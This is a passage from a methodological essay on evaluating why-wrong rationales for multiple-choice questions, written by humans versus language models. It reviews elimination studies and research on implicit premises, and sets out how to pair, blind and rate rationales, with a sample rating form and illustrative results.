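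For option D of the speed-camera question, the subquestion might be "Why does the cost of the cameras not weaken the mayor's claim?" The model would have to pick the rationale about cost over three others, about traffic, the next town and drivers' feelings.

If one of the four rationales had failed the earlier matching test, the researchers replaced it with "None of the above choices". They kept a subquestion if at least two of three workers answered it correctly, or if all three chose "None of the above choices", which then became the correct answer. This left 3,003 of 3,824 subquestions. Three new workers then answered each one, and their majority vote provided the human score.

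| Who answered | Why the correct option is right | Why an incorrect option is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.0% | 78.9% |
| Best model for each type | 90.0% (LLaMA 2 70B) | 59.1% (Flan-UL2) |
| InstructGPT | 88.4% | 57.1% |
| InstructGPT without the subquestion's wording | 89.7% | 31.5% |

The models nearly matched people at recognizing why the right answer is right, but trailed them by about 20 percentage points at recognizing why a wrong answer is wrong. People also scored 14 points lower on the second task than on the first. The human scores are slightly inflated because the researchers had already removed subquestions that other people couldn't answer and then combined three votes. Guessing would give a score of about 25%.

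Models that did well on the main questions did not always do well on the subquestions about incorrect options. LLaMA 2 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 80.3% of the main questions correctly but only 49.4% of those subquestions. Flan-UL2, a smaller Google model, did best on the subquestions about incorrect options, although it got only 56.2% of the main questions right. InstructGPT's accuracy on these subquestions was only slightly higher, at 60.7%, when the researchers counted only the main questions it had answered correctly.

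Negation does not seem to explain the gap, although a question about why something is *not* a mistake is awkward to read. The researchers removed the subquestion and asked InstructGPT only which of the four rationales belonged to a given option. If the wording had been the problem, accuracy on incorrect options should have risen, but it fell from 57.1% to 31.5%, while accuracy on correct options hardly changed.

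This rules out the wording of the subquestions as the main cause, but not negation in general, because many rationales for rejecting an option themselves contain a "not". The size of the fall is also odd, because workers wrote each rationale to fit only one option, so matching the rationale's topic to the option's should often work. InstructGPT may have tended to pick the rationale for the question's correct answer, whichever option it was asked about. Counting how often its wrong picks were that rationale would test this.

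Another check suggests that the subquestions are less demanding than they seem. When the researchers removed the passage, InstructGPT's accuracy on the main questions fell by 23 to 30 points. Its accuracy on the subquestions fell by only about 4 points without example questions in the prompt, and not at all with five. The wording of a subquestion evidently contains strong clues about which rationale fits it. A high score therefore doesn't require much understanding of the argument, which makes the low scores on incorrect options more striking.

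### Process of elimination

The models in these tests chose among human rationales. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, had models write their own reasons for rejecting an option. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets about everyday knowledge and science, and kept only the correct option and one incorrect option for each question. The models either tried to pick the correct option or used process of elimination and tried to pick the incorrect one. With two options, both strategies should lead to the same answer.

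Every model was less accurate at eliminating wrong answers than at choosing correct ones, on every dataset. The models were GPT-3.5, three sizes of LLaMA 2 and three sizes of Falcon, an open model family. The smallest models often did worse at elimination than a coin toss, which suggests that they were picking the correct option even after seeing ten examples of the task. The gap between elimination and choosing the correct answer was narrower for larger models.

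GPT-3.5's answers were also inconsistent. When it reasoned in writing before answering, its choices under the two strategies matched on 76% to 86% of questions, depending on the dataset. When it repeated the direct strategy, its choices matched at least 95% of the time, so random variation can't explain the inconsistency.

The researchers then read 50 rationales from failed eliminations by the largest models. Most of the failures were reasoning errors or what they call misaligned rationales, which support the option or give no reason to reject it. Many of the misaligned rationales came from questions that already contained a "not", such as what somebody would not do, so rejecting an option required a double negation. The researchers suspect that training data contains far more explanations of why answers are correct than of why they are incorrect, but they did not test this.

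They also point out that some options are hard to reject on their own. If a question asks for 2 + 2 × 2 and offers 4 and 6, the natural reason to reject 4 is that the answer is 6. They avoided mathematics questions because their prompts told the models to argue about one option without discussing the other. Human writers face the same difficulty. A rationale that rejects 4 by working out the right answer is necessary, but it would work equally well against 5 or 7. It is specific only if it also identifies a mistake that leads to 4, such as working out 2 × 2 and forgetting to add the other 2.

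Balepur and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on multiple-choice evaluation, present these findings and the subquestion results as evidence that models explain their answers inconsistently. That interpretation is fair for elimination, where the models wrote the reasons, but too strong for the subquestions, where they wrote none.

### Elimination in newer models

All of those models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones appear to handle elimination better, though not with full consistency. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two small models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, either which options were correct or which were incorrect, using academic questions in English and medical questions in Chinese. Accuracy was similar for both wordings. Qwen, for instance, scored 65.5% and 65.4% on the academic questions, and the largest difference for either model was under three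 points. In 2023, models of this size had often done worse than chance at elimination, although the questions and prompts were different.

The models did not get the same questions right under both wordings, however. Of the questions that a model answered correctly under at least one wording, it answered only 73% to 79% correctly under both. Qwen, for example, answered about 56% of the academic questions correctly under both wordings and another 18% under only one. The researchers also copied some of the model's internal activity from one version of a prompt to the other. This changed the answers and raised the share answered correctly under both wordings from 73–79% to 77–82%, so the wording had affected the computation behind the answer.

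The evidence on stronger models is harder to interpret. In *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025) collected 10,576 questions from exams such as the GMAT and GRE, and tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the models incorrect options with rationales based on typical misconceptions, and asked them to accept or reject each option. They report that GPT-5 and Claude did notably worse at this than at solving the problems, but they scored the problem-solving step by step with different measures, such as similarity to a reference text, so the size of the drop means little. The task also tests a different skill from writing good rationales.

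Models that answer questions about images show a clearer loss. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested whether telling such models to reject three options and keep the remaining one would correct their preference for long answers. Every model became less accurate, and the preference grew stronger. The models' justifications usually sounded plausible but did not consistently rest on evidence in the image or the text.

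These results suggest that the problem probably outlasted the models of 2023. They don't show how large it is now for the best models, or whether current models write worse reasons for rejecting options than people do. Running the original subquestions on a current model would answer this more directly, preferably with the passage removed in some trials to measure how well the model can answer from the wording alone.

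### Do models leave more unsaid than people?

Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Most rationales are enthymemes, so research on unstated premises is relevant to what they omit. Some of this research uses much newer models, and it suggests that models now leave less unstated than people do.

In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,175 arguments from sources such as debating handbooks, newspaper columns and language models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite each one as a full list of premises leading to a conclusion. GPT-5.2 then labelled each premise as stated or implicit in the original text.

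| Source | Average words | Average premises | Implicit premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debating handbook, 1950 edition | 43 | 5.6 | 47% |
| Debating handbook, 2010 edition | 84 | 5.8 | 52% |
| Procon.org, a debate website | 178 | 6.5 | 45% |
| Anthropic's persuasion dataset | 252 | 8.5 | 40% |
| *New York Times* debate column | 398 | 8.1 | 42% |
| Model-written arguments | 333 | 9.1 | 38% |
| Model-written arguments with deliberate fallacies | 296 | 8.4 | 36% |

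The researchers count the first five sources as human-written and conclude that models argue more directly. Weighted by the number of arguments, the average share of implicit premises is about 46% for the human sources and 38% for the models.

Length accounts for some of this gap. The handbook entries are short notes that leave a lot out, while the model-written arguments run to about 300 words. The newspaper columns are a fairer comparison because they are slightly longer than the model-written arguments, and the gap between the two is about four points. With this many arguments, that gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it is small.

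The method of reconstruction may also favour long arguments. When the stated reasons make a conclusion likely but not certain, the method adds a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Hardly anyone writes such a sentence, so it normally counts as implicit. One such premise makes up 18% of the total in an average entry from the 1950 handbook but only 11% in an average model-written argument. The labelling may also be biased, because GPT-5.2 was judging texts that it and closely related models had written.

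Even if models state more of their premises, this need not conflict with what Kawabata and Sugawara saw. The models in the newer study were building their own arguments and could choose premises they were able to state. To write a rationale for an exam question, a model has to find the assumption behind someone else's argument. The share of implicit premises also doesn't show which premises are missing. A rationale for choosing A could state that cameras cost money, that towns want safe roads and that traffic fell, and still omit the link between traffic and accidents.

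A closer test is whether a model can supply a missing premise on request. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, gave DeepSeek v3.2 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts. They told it whether the first statement supported or contradicted the second, and asked for the premises connecting them. A separate program translated the statements and premises into logic and checked how the two statements were related. On 420 pairs, the program identified the relation correctly 42.6% of the time without added premises, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with four. Guessing would give about 33%.

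The added premises evidently helped, but the model knew how the two statements were related when it wrote the premises, and that knowledge may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also asked for no premises when the statements were unrelated. A failed check doesn't necessarily mean the premise was bad, because the translation into logic can also be wrong.

One example also shows that a longer chain isn't necessarily a better rationale. The first statement is that landfills produce a lot of odor, and the second that they are a bad way to handle trash. Asked for one premise, the model wrote that odor is a negative environmental impact, which is enough. Asked for a longer chain, it went from odor to poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution and damage to health. A reader could doubt that the smell indicates harmful gases and still object to landfills because of the smell.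 The extra steps make the argument more explicit but aren't needed for the verdict.

### Is leaving out a premise a fault?

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) reviews several reasons people leave premises out, some good and some bad. Leaving out the obvious follows the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say no more than necessary. But speakers also omit premises they would have trouble defending. In research on Italian campaign slogans, voters largely accepted contestable claims that a slogan implied but objected when a pilot version stated them outright.

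A rationale can omit a premise that most readers would accept but some would reject. Most adults would fill in "fewer cars mean fewer accidents" without noticing, but someone who thinks drivers speed on empty roads would not. A rationale that skips this step hides the point these readers disagree on.

Readers are hard to rely on because they fill gaps differently. Pastor and Oostdijk had five trained annotators look for unstated premises or conclusions in 1,482 tweets about vaccines and immigration. At least three annotators worked independently on each tweet and wrote out the argument as they understood it. They agreed moderately on whether anything was missing (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.516).

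Agreement depended heavily on who was annotating. It was above 0.7 in the two batches that the first three annotators shared and below 0.4 in the two that included the fifth, although everyone had the same guidelines. Annotators disagreed, for example, about a tweet that sarcastically listed the choices open to people who refuse a vaccine. One thought the unstated conclusion was that there is no real choice, while two others saw no missing conclusion.

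These figures don't transfer directly to exam rationales. The tweets were chosen from controversial subjects, and the annotators counted an omission only if it expressed a stance on vaccines or immigration. A neutral link, such as the one between traffic and accidents, would not have counted. Exam passages are also written more carefully than tweets. But the disagreement isn't limited to political arguments. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a 2016 study by Boltužić and Šnajder in which annotators wrote the premises connecting 500 pairs of claims from online debates. Their wordings overlapped by only 32%, though some may have expressed the same idea in different words.

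Enthymemes are also hard to detect automatically. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, a follow-up on the same tweets, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) trained small language models to detect them. None scored much above 0.67 on F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. More data and extra features did not help. The models recognized tweets with nothing missing fairly reliably, but they rarely flagged tweets with something missing, and they missed arguments whose links the reader had to infer. Part of the low performance reflects disagreement among the annotators, because a detector can't match conflicting labels.

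Whether an omission is a fault depends on who will read the rationale. "Traffic fell by a third that month" may be enough for someone who chose A and wants to confirm the reason. Someone who chose B may not have realized that the question is about other possible causes, and needs the missing step. Kawabata and Sugawara required their writers to state the background knowledge, so the writers did not have to decide whether to include it. Under that requirement, leaving it out is a fault in a human or a model rationale, but a comparison is fair only if both writers were given the requirement.

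## How should human and model rationales be paired and blinded?

A fair comparison pairs a human rationale with a model rationale that argues for the same verdict on the same option of the same question. If the human rationale is for choosing A and the model's is for rejecting D, raters may prefer the human one only because right answers are easier to defend. Different verdicts on the same question are worse, because raters then partly grade the answers, as they did in Yang and colleagues' medical study when GPT-4V was wrong.

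The researcher tells both the human writer and the model which option is correct before they start. The check marks and crosses that Kawabata and Sugawara showed their writers can also go into a model's prompt.

### Giving both writers the same task

The person and the model should get the same instructions, word for word. Kawabata and Sugawara's instructions to their crowdworkers are a good template, because several of the rules also make the source harder to guess. Each rationale must be a single sentence that makes sense without the question. The writer may not call the option correct or incorrect, so no rationale opens with "This option is wrong because". The writer must also avoid vague references. In one practice passage, two people each take a car without permission, and one of the cars is damaged. "The statement is not a general principle" is not an acceptable reason for rejecting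 an option, because a reader can't tell which statement is meant. The corrected version mentions the damaged car and explains that the damage is a fact in the passage.

The model in Kawabata and Sugawara's own comparison probably followed different rules. Its prompt resembled their chain-of-thought prompt, where each solved question ended with "Therefore the answer is" and an option number. They don't say whether the rationales they judged still had this ending. If so, they could immediately tell which ones the model wrote.

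The human and model writers also need the same worked examples, including some for rejected options. Models imitate their examples, as GPT-3 did, so a model given worse examples than the human writers will write worse rationales.

Human and model rationales must also get the same amount of revision. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, Alnomasy, Alrashedi and colleagues (2026) compared whole exam questions, 25 by ChatGPT and 25 by nursing educators, written for the same course objectives. Experts refined ChatGPT's questions over repeated rounds of prompting, while each educator reviewed their own question once. ChatGPT's questions scored slightly higher on most of the qualities rated, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra refinement may be the reason. The simplest rule for rationales is to allow the human writer and the model one draft each. Researchers who discard weak human rationales should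 apply the same filter to the model's.

The human writers must also write the rationales themselves. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), trained researchers answered physicians' questions about difficult cases, for comparison with three AI systems. The researchers could search the medical literature but could not use a language model, even to find sources. Online crowdworkers need the same rule, though it is much harder to enforce for them.

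A length limit matters because judges tend to prefer longer texts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answer in a pair of clinical answers was systematically longer but no safer. A limit of about 35 words would suit exam rationales. Those in RULE average roughly two dozen words, so this would leave room for a warrant.

Writers should work within the length limit from the start, because cutting a finished rationale could remove the clause that contains the warrant. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut conversations with human and AI mathematics tutors to the first five turns because raters took too long over full ones. They suspect that human tutors start slowly and make faster progress in the later turns, which the raters never saw.

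Adjusting the results for length afterwards carries a similar risk. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) point out in *What Wins a Vote?* that a longer answer may be more complete, so the adjustment can remove real quality along with bias. For example, a rationale that says only "Traffic fell by a third" is shorter but less complete than one that also explains why traffic matters.

### Removing clues to the source

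Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers. Answers with more bold text won more often, and a difference of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning after the researchers accounted for the models involved, length, other formatting and language. When they adjusted the site's ranking for all these features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The data can't establish that bold text caused the votes, but raters don't need it to judge necessity. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences between AI answers, treats citations as another feature that could sway raters.

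The one-sentence rule already removes headings and lists, but bold text, unusual punctuation and stock phrases such as "It is important to note that" remain. Researchers should write down the permitted edits before they see the rationales, then have a script or an assistant who doesn't know the sources apply them to both the human and model rationales. They can then put everything into one template, as Alnomasy and colleagues did with identical layout, numbering and font.

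Spelling and punctuation are also worth correcting, since mistakes in them have nothing to do with necessity or specificity. The human tutors in Pal Chowdhury and colleagues' study had no spell-checker, and the researchers suspect that typos and missing capitals made the tutors look less engaging.

Using a model to polish the human texts would bias the comparison by crediting people with specificity that the model had added. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), a study of explanations for unlikely outcomes in pictures, human explanations averaged 2.29 on a five-level specificity scale and model explanations averaged 3.46. The researchers wanted better explanations, so they had GPT-4o improve the human ones, which then averaged 3.63.

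Editing can't remove every trace of style. On Compar:IA, varied vocabulary was even more strongly associated with winning than bold text was, and nobody can standardise vocabulary without rewriting the rationale. Researchers still need to check whether raters can tell human and model rationales apart.

### Sides, ties and separate questions

Each pair appears side by side, and the human rationale should be on the left half the time. People may not need this precaution, since the first of the two answers won 49.94% of the Compar:IA votes, but it takes no extra work. An exact split is better than tossing a coin for each pair. With 50 pairs, a coin would put the human rationale on the same side at least 30 times in about one study out of five. *Open-Form Geometric Style Transfer* (2026), a study of computer-generated lettering and symbols, used an exact split and mirrored the sides between editions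 of its questionnaire, so any preference for one side cancelled out.

Each rater should see the pairs in a different order. Alnomasy and colleagues showed all 27 raters their 50 questions in the same shuffled order, so any effect of tiredness fell on the same questions for every rater. A rater should also see rationales for only one option from each question, because a good reason for choosing A reveals much of what is wrong with B, C and D and would affect how the rater reads the rationales for those options.

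Studies differ on whether to let raters declare a tie. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), a study of generated images, left out a "no preference" button so that participants could not give up on a hard pair too early. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues included a "Both are Equal" button because some of their excerpts were too short to judge, but they asked raters to use it sparingly.

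Raters judging necessity and specificity should be able to answer "left only", "right only", "both" or "neither", because two rationales can both meet a criterion or both fail it. A forced choice between two necessary rationales would make raters choose on something else, probably the wording. Researchers should report "both" and "neither" separately, since both answers are ties but the model's rationale meets the criterion only in the first. A forced choice is still useful for overall preference, as long as that question comes last.

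Necessity and specificity need separate questions, not the single verdict Kawabata and Sugawara used, but even separate questions may not be enough. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues asked about engagement, empathy, scaffolding (helping pupils to reach the answer themselves) and conciseness on four separate screens. Even so, one rater's answers about the four qualities agreed with each other more than different raters' answers about the same quality did. Raters apparently formed a general impression and applied it to everything. They chose the AI tutor's conversation as more concise 74% of the time when it was shorter, but chose the human tutor's only 40% of the time when that was shorter.

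A stronger precaution is to give each rater only one criterion. If there are too few raters for that, they can judge all the pairs for specificity in one session and for necessity in another, a few days later.

### What the rater should know

The rater needs the passage, the question and all the options, including the wrong ones, which Wiegreffe and colleagues hid. Missing context can make a sensible text look bad. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues' raters compared an AI tutor with a human tutor without seeing the pupil's written solution. They found the AI tutor more engaging, by 1.42 on a scale from −5 to 5, when it continued from a usable part of that solution. The score fell to −0.84 when nothing was usable and the AI tutor started afresh. The researchers think the raters saw no reason for the fresh start and took it for a failure to engage with the pupil's work.

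It is harder to decide whether to reveal the gold answer. Mishra and colleagues found that people mark down rationales for answers they dispute, and even careful readers dispute some gold answers. When Kawabata and Sugawara had three qualified workers answer each of the main questions in RULE, the majority was right 91.5% of the time. On about one question in twelve, then, the workers either chose a different answer or failed to reach a majority. Revealing the gold answer prevents such disagreements from affecting the ratings.

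Showing writers the gold answer also hides what happens when the model is wrong. Somebody who asks a chatbot an exam question has no answer key, and a convincing defence of the wrong option would hurt them most. The solution is to run one comparison in which both writers know the gold answer and another in which neither does, and each picks an option and defends it.

Researchers should report the second comparison separately for questions the model answered correctly and questions it answered incorrectly, because the two results can differ sharply, as they did for GPT-4V. They should split the human rationales the same way, since human writers will also make mistakes. When the two writers defend different options, raters should score each rationale on its own, because choosing between them makes little sense.

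### Why raters should answer first

A rationale can change what its reader thinks of the option. Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Everything is Plausible* with 100 questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQa, which covers social situations. For each question, they took the gold answer and one random distractor and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each. Online workers then read one or both of an option's arguments and rated how plausible the option was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each combination.

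| Option | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, gold answer | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQa, distractor | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, gold answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, distractor | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study with its own raters, so it is safest to compare the "for" and "against" columns. Readers who saw the supporting argument rated the same option 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than readers who saw the opposing one. The arguments did not have to contain new evidence. For example, one question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the gold answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o argued for this answer by calling the bedroom a private space, and against it by calling it a communal space shared in many households.

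Oddly, supporting arguments lowered the ratings of gold answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing that an obvious answer is merely plausible makes it seem weaker. The change of raters might also have contributed. Argument length made almost no difference, which seems to conflict with the evidence that raters prefer longer texts. But one model wrote all these arguments to the same instructions, so their lengths may have varied too little to show an effect.

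Raters should choose an option before they read any rationale. If they answer afterwards, the researcher can't separate their own view from the one they have just read. The researcher can then reveal the gold answer and later check whether raters who had chosen a different option gave lower scores. Committing to an answer might make some raters defend it, but both rationales in a pair argue for the same answer, so this should lower both scores about equally.

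Raters don't need to know that a model wrote anything. Alnomasy and colleagues told their raters only that they would be evaluating graduate-level nursing questions, and Pal Chowdhury and colleagues also did not reveal that AI was involved. The physicians in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study knew that a human had written one of the four answers, but not which one. Raters who know this may try to identify the human answer when they are supposed to be judging quality.

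### Checking whether the blinding worked

After the last rating, the researcher tells raters that a model wrote some of the rationales and asks them to guess the source of each. Asking earlier would lead raters to look for clues to the source while they rate. If half the rationales come from each source, random guessing will be correct about 50% of the time.

The nursing educators identified the source correctly 51.4% of the time. If their 1,350 guesses were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so as a group they could hardly tell the sources apart. One or two raters might still have been able to, which is a reason to look at each person's guesses as well.

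The check turned out very differently in *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education* (Stephenson, Morrigan and colleagues, 2026). A reviewer compared feedback from a customised version of ChatGPT with feedback from a faculty member on five students' short written answers. The reviewer was not told the sources and rated the two kinds of feedback about equally, but then correctly identified all five AI texts and four of the five faculty ones. Random guessing would do that well about 1% of the time. The blinding therefore didn't work, and five pairs were far too few to show that the two sources were equally good. The paper doesn't report how the reviewer recognised the AI feedback, but students who received it mentioned graphic icons and highlighted links to the marking scheme, so the format is a likely explanation.

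People usually find it hard to tell model-written prose from human prose. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news texts by six models from human ones. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) lists four earlier studies with the same outcome, one with applied linguists as judges. Language models may be better at this, as the title of *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) indicates, so hiding the source may not blind a model judge.

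Readers can score well on one kind of text because they choose that answer often, even when it is wrong. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants read research abstracts and guessed whether each was human-written, model-written or written by a human and edited by a model. They correctly identified 18 of 33 edited abstracts, above the chance level of one in three, but also gave that answer for 15 of 32 human-written abstracts. Researchers should therefore always compare readers' guesses across sources.

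One participant in the same study thought a model had written an abstract because of its jarring, "unnecessarily complicated phrases", but a person had written it. Raters may thus attribute to a model whatever they dislike, so a link between guesses and ratings doesn't show that prejudice against AI lowered the ratings. The form should therefore ask raters how they identified the source. If they recognised an icon or a stock phrase, the researcher can remove it and repeat the comparison with new raters. But if they recognised the model because its rationale never gave a reason, that fault should stay, because it is what the study is meant to measure.

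A study can also measure how much knowing the source affects ratings. Ben Shitrit and colleagues had five physicians rate AI answers in two rounds, knowing which system wrote each answer only in the first round. The median rating was 4 out of 5 in both. However, the second round used different clinical questions, and in the first the physicians had questioned the systems themselves. A better-controlled test would show two groups of raters the same pairs and label the sources for only one group.

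### Choosing the raters

Crowdworkers are cheap and plentiful, and on everyday questions they know as much as anyone. But when asked which rationale they prefer overall, they tend to choose the more fluent one, as the CommonsenseQA comparisons showed. Researchers also can't rely on what crowdworkers say about themselves. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues recruited people who reported teaching experience through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, but Prolific doesn't verify those reports.

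For logic questions, the best raters are probably crowdworkers who have passed a test and had some training. Kawabata and Sugawara's entry test would work for raters as well as writers. In a second stage, candidates could sort rationales with known faults, such as the four for option A of the speed-camera question. But raters trained on the same examples may agree with each other partly because of that training.

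Rationales for medical and legal questions need expert raters, since laypeople often can't tell whether a rationale is true or what would follow if it were false. Trained non-experts might still be able to rate specificity. But experts don't automatically check what they read. In Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, physicians' satisfaction with an answer did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of its citations, even though the questions came from their own practice. So experts should get a separate question about accuracy and enough time to look things up.

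Expertise might also make blinding harder. Loth and colleagues found that participants who reported more knowledge of the field judged more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35, though the experienced nursing educators still did no better than chance. People who wrote the rationales or designed the study should not rate them, because they may recognise the texts and they know what result they hope for.

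### A rating form for one pair

The form below is for two invented rationales for rejecting option B of the speed-camera question ("The next town has cameras too"). The rationales are almost the same length, and neither states the verdict.

For specificity, the expected answer is "both", because no other option mentions the next town. For necessity, the expected answer is "left only". Even if the mayor's claim covered other towns, B would still fail, because it gives no information about accidents there. Pairs with known answers like these are useful for training raters. In the study itself, each rater would ideally see only one of steps 3 and 4.

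| Step | What the rater sees | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The passage, the question and all four options. "Which fact most weakens the mayor's claim?" | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | "The correct answer is A. Here are two reasons for rejecting B." **Left:** Knowing that the next town has cameras does not tell us whether accidents fell there. **Right:** The mayor's claim concerns this town, so cameras in the next town do not affect it. | None; the rater reads both |
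| 3 | "Which rationale supports rejecting B and would not fit another option equally well?" | Left only, right only, both, neither |
| 4 | "Suppose a rationale is false. For which one would that leave no good reason to reject B?" | Left only, right only, both, neither |
| 5 | "Overall, which rationale better justifies rejecting B?" | Left, right |
| 6, after the last pair of the study | "A language model wrote some of these texts. Who wrote each one, and what made you think so?" | Person or model for each text, and a comment |

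## How can specificity be tested directly?

If a rationale is specific, a reader who doesn't know which option it belongs to should be able to work it out. Kawabata and Sugawara checked their crowdworkers' rationales this way, in what they call an alignment test:

1. A worker who did not write the rationale reads the passage, the question and all four options, with marks showing which option is correct.
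2. The worker reads one rationale and picks the option it supports.
3. The rationale stays in the pool if the worker picks the option its writer had in mind.

In the practice example, a town council wants to rename North Tarrytown "Sleepy Hollow" to attract tourists, and the question asks what the council's argument assumes. The rationale is that the town can profit from the new name without creating tourist facilities. It belongs to an incorrect option about improving those facilities cheaply. The word "supports" is confusing here because the rationale is a reason to reject the option. A clearer instruction would be "Which option is this a reason for choosing or rejecting?"

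The test costs 30 cents and takes about a minute per rationale. Of 4,800 rationales, 3,828 (80%) passed. In an earlier paper in Japanese, *読解問題における論理推論の一貫性評価* (川畑 and 菅原, 2023), the same researchers ran the test on 2,400 rationales and kept 1,860 (78%). Their example of a rationale too vague to keep is "Because this is not mentioned in the passage."

### How often guessing succeeds

The pass rate is not quite the share of rationales that are specific. Careless raters fail some good rationales, and lucky guesses let some bad ones through. With four options, a rationale that fits all of them equally passes one rater 25% of the time. Extra raters make this less likely:

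- At least two of three raters guess correctly: 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%
- All three guess correctly: 0.25³ = 1.6%

Requiring all three raters to agree removes more good rationales than requiring two out of three. If each rater independently matches a specific rationale correctly 90% of the time, all three will do so 73% of the time, and at least two will do so 97% of the time. Two out of three is therefore a reasonable rule when good rationales are hard to replace.

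Kawabata and Sugawara seem to have used one rater per rationale. Suppose all 972 failures came from rationales that fitted all four options, so that raters had to guess. They would guess wrong three-quarters of the time, which implies 1,296 such rationales. The other 324 would have passed by luck and would make up about 8% of the final pool. This estimate is rough because some rationales fit two options and some raters make mistakes.

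Marking the correct answer makes guessing easier. "This is irrelevant to the mayor's claim" is obviously a reason for rejecting an option, so a rater who knows that A is correct only has to choose among B, C and D. The chance of passing one rater rises to 33%, and of passing two of three to 26%. The problem is worse for selective rationales. "This is the strongest objection to the mayor's claim" could be about any correct answer, but it would pass every time because only A is marked correct.

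Hiding the marks helps only if raters can't answer the question themselves. For selective rationales, a better solution is to replace one distractor with a second correct option, such as "Police patrols doubled that month." The rationale that another possible cause counts against the mayor's claim then fits both correct options, while the rationale that fewer cars mean fewer accidents still fits only A.

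### Comparing human and model rationales

To compare human and model rationales, researchers can mix those written for the same options, hide who wrote them and have three raters match each rationale to an option. Any carelessness by the raters then affects both sources about equally. Each rater should see only one rationale per question, because someone who has already matched a rationale to D is less likely to choose D again. The human rationales should also be unfiltered, unlike those in RULE, which have already passed this test.

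People should do the matching, since InstructGPT was poor at it for incorrect options. Researchers can compare the two pass rates and should also look at which options raters chose by mistake. The invented results below are for four model rationales about the speed-camera question, each shown to 20 raters.

| Intended option | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Chose D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **19** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
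| B | 2 | **16** | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | **10** | 9 |
| D | 1 | 6 | 7 | **6** |

The bold numbers are correct matches. They add up to 51 out of 80, a pass rate of 64%, and most of the errors come from two of the rationales. Raters split almost evenly between C and D on the rationale for C. That rationale might have been "A drawback of the cameras is not evidence that they failed to reduce accidents", which applies to both drivers' dislike and the extra cost. Raters' choices for the last rationale are spread over all three incorrect options, as they would be for a blanket dismissal, and its six correct matches are about what guessing would produce.

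When raters must pick one of only three options, a rationale that fits more than one can still pass through a lucky guess. Raters could instead tick every option that the rationale fits, and it would pass only if they ticked the intended one alone. This is closer to the definition of specificity and makes lucky guesses less likely, though some raters will tend to tick more options than others.

### Rationales that repeat their option

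The main flaw of the alignment test is that a rationale can pass by repeating its option. "That the cameras cost more than planned does not weaken the mayor's claim" matches D, but it gives no reason for rejecting D. This is called label leakage, and Kawabata and Sugawara may have encouraged it by instructing writers to "try incorporating some of the content of the corresponding option".

They acknowledge that the test can't exclude such rationales, and all four that they found in their samples had passed it. One of the four is debatable. The option was that eye orientation speed correlates with intelligence but not with overall health, and the rationale was that this speed is closely associated with overall health. The two share most of their words, but the rationale contradicts the option, which can be a good reason to reject that option. Counting shared words would therefore flag some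 sound rationales.

One control is to mask the words that a rationale shares with its option and rerun the test. The rationale about cost becomes "That the cameras [...] does not weaken the mayor's claim." The masked version still contains a clue, since D is the only option with "the cameras" as its subject. Masking also misses paraphrases such as "Going over budget does not weaken the mayor's claim." It is safer to have an editor replace anything that restates the option, even in paraphrase, with "this fact".

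| Intended option | Original rationale | After the edit | Now fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | With a third fewer cars on the road, accidents would have fallen even without the cameras. | Given this fact, accidents would have fallen even without the cameras. | A |
| B | Knowing that the next town has cameras does not tell us whether accidents fell there. | Knowing this fact does not tell us whether accidents fell there. | B |
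| D | That the cameras cost more than planned does not weaken the mayor's claim. | This fact does not weaken the mayor's claim. | B, C, D |
| D | What the cameras cost has no bearing on whether they prevented accidents. | This fact has no bearing on whether the cameras prevented accidents. | B, C, D |

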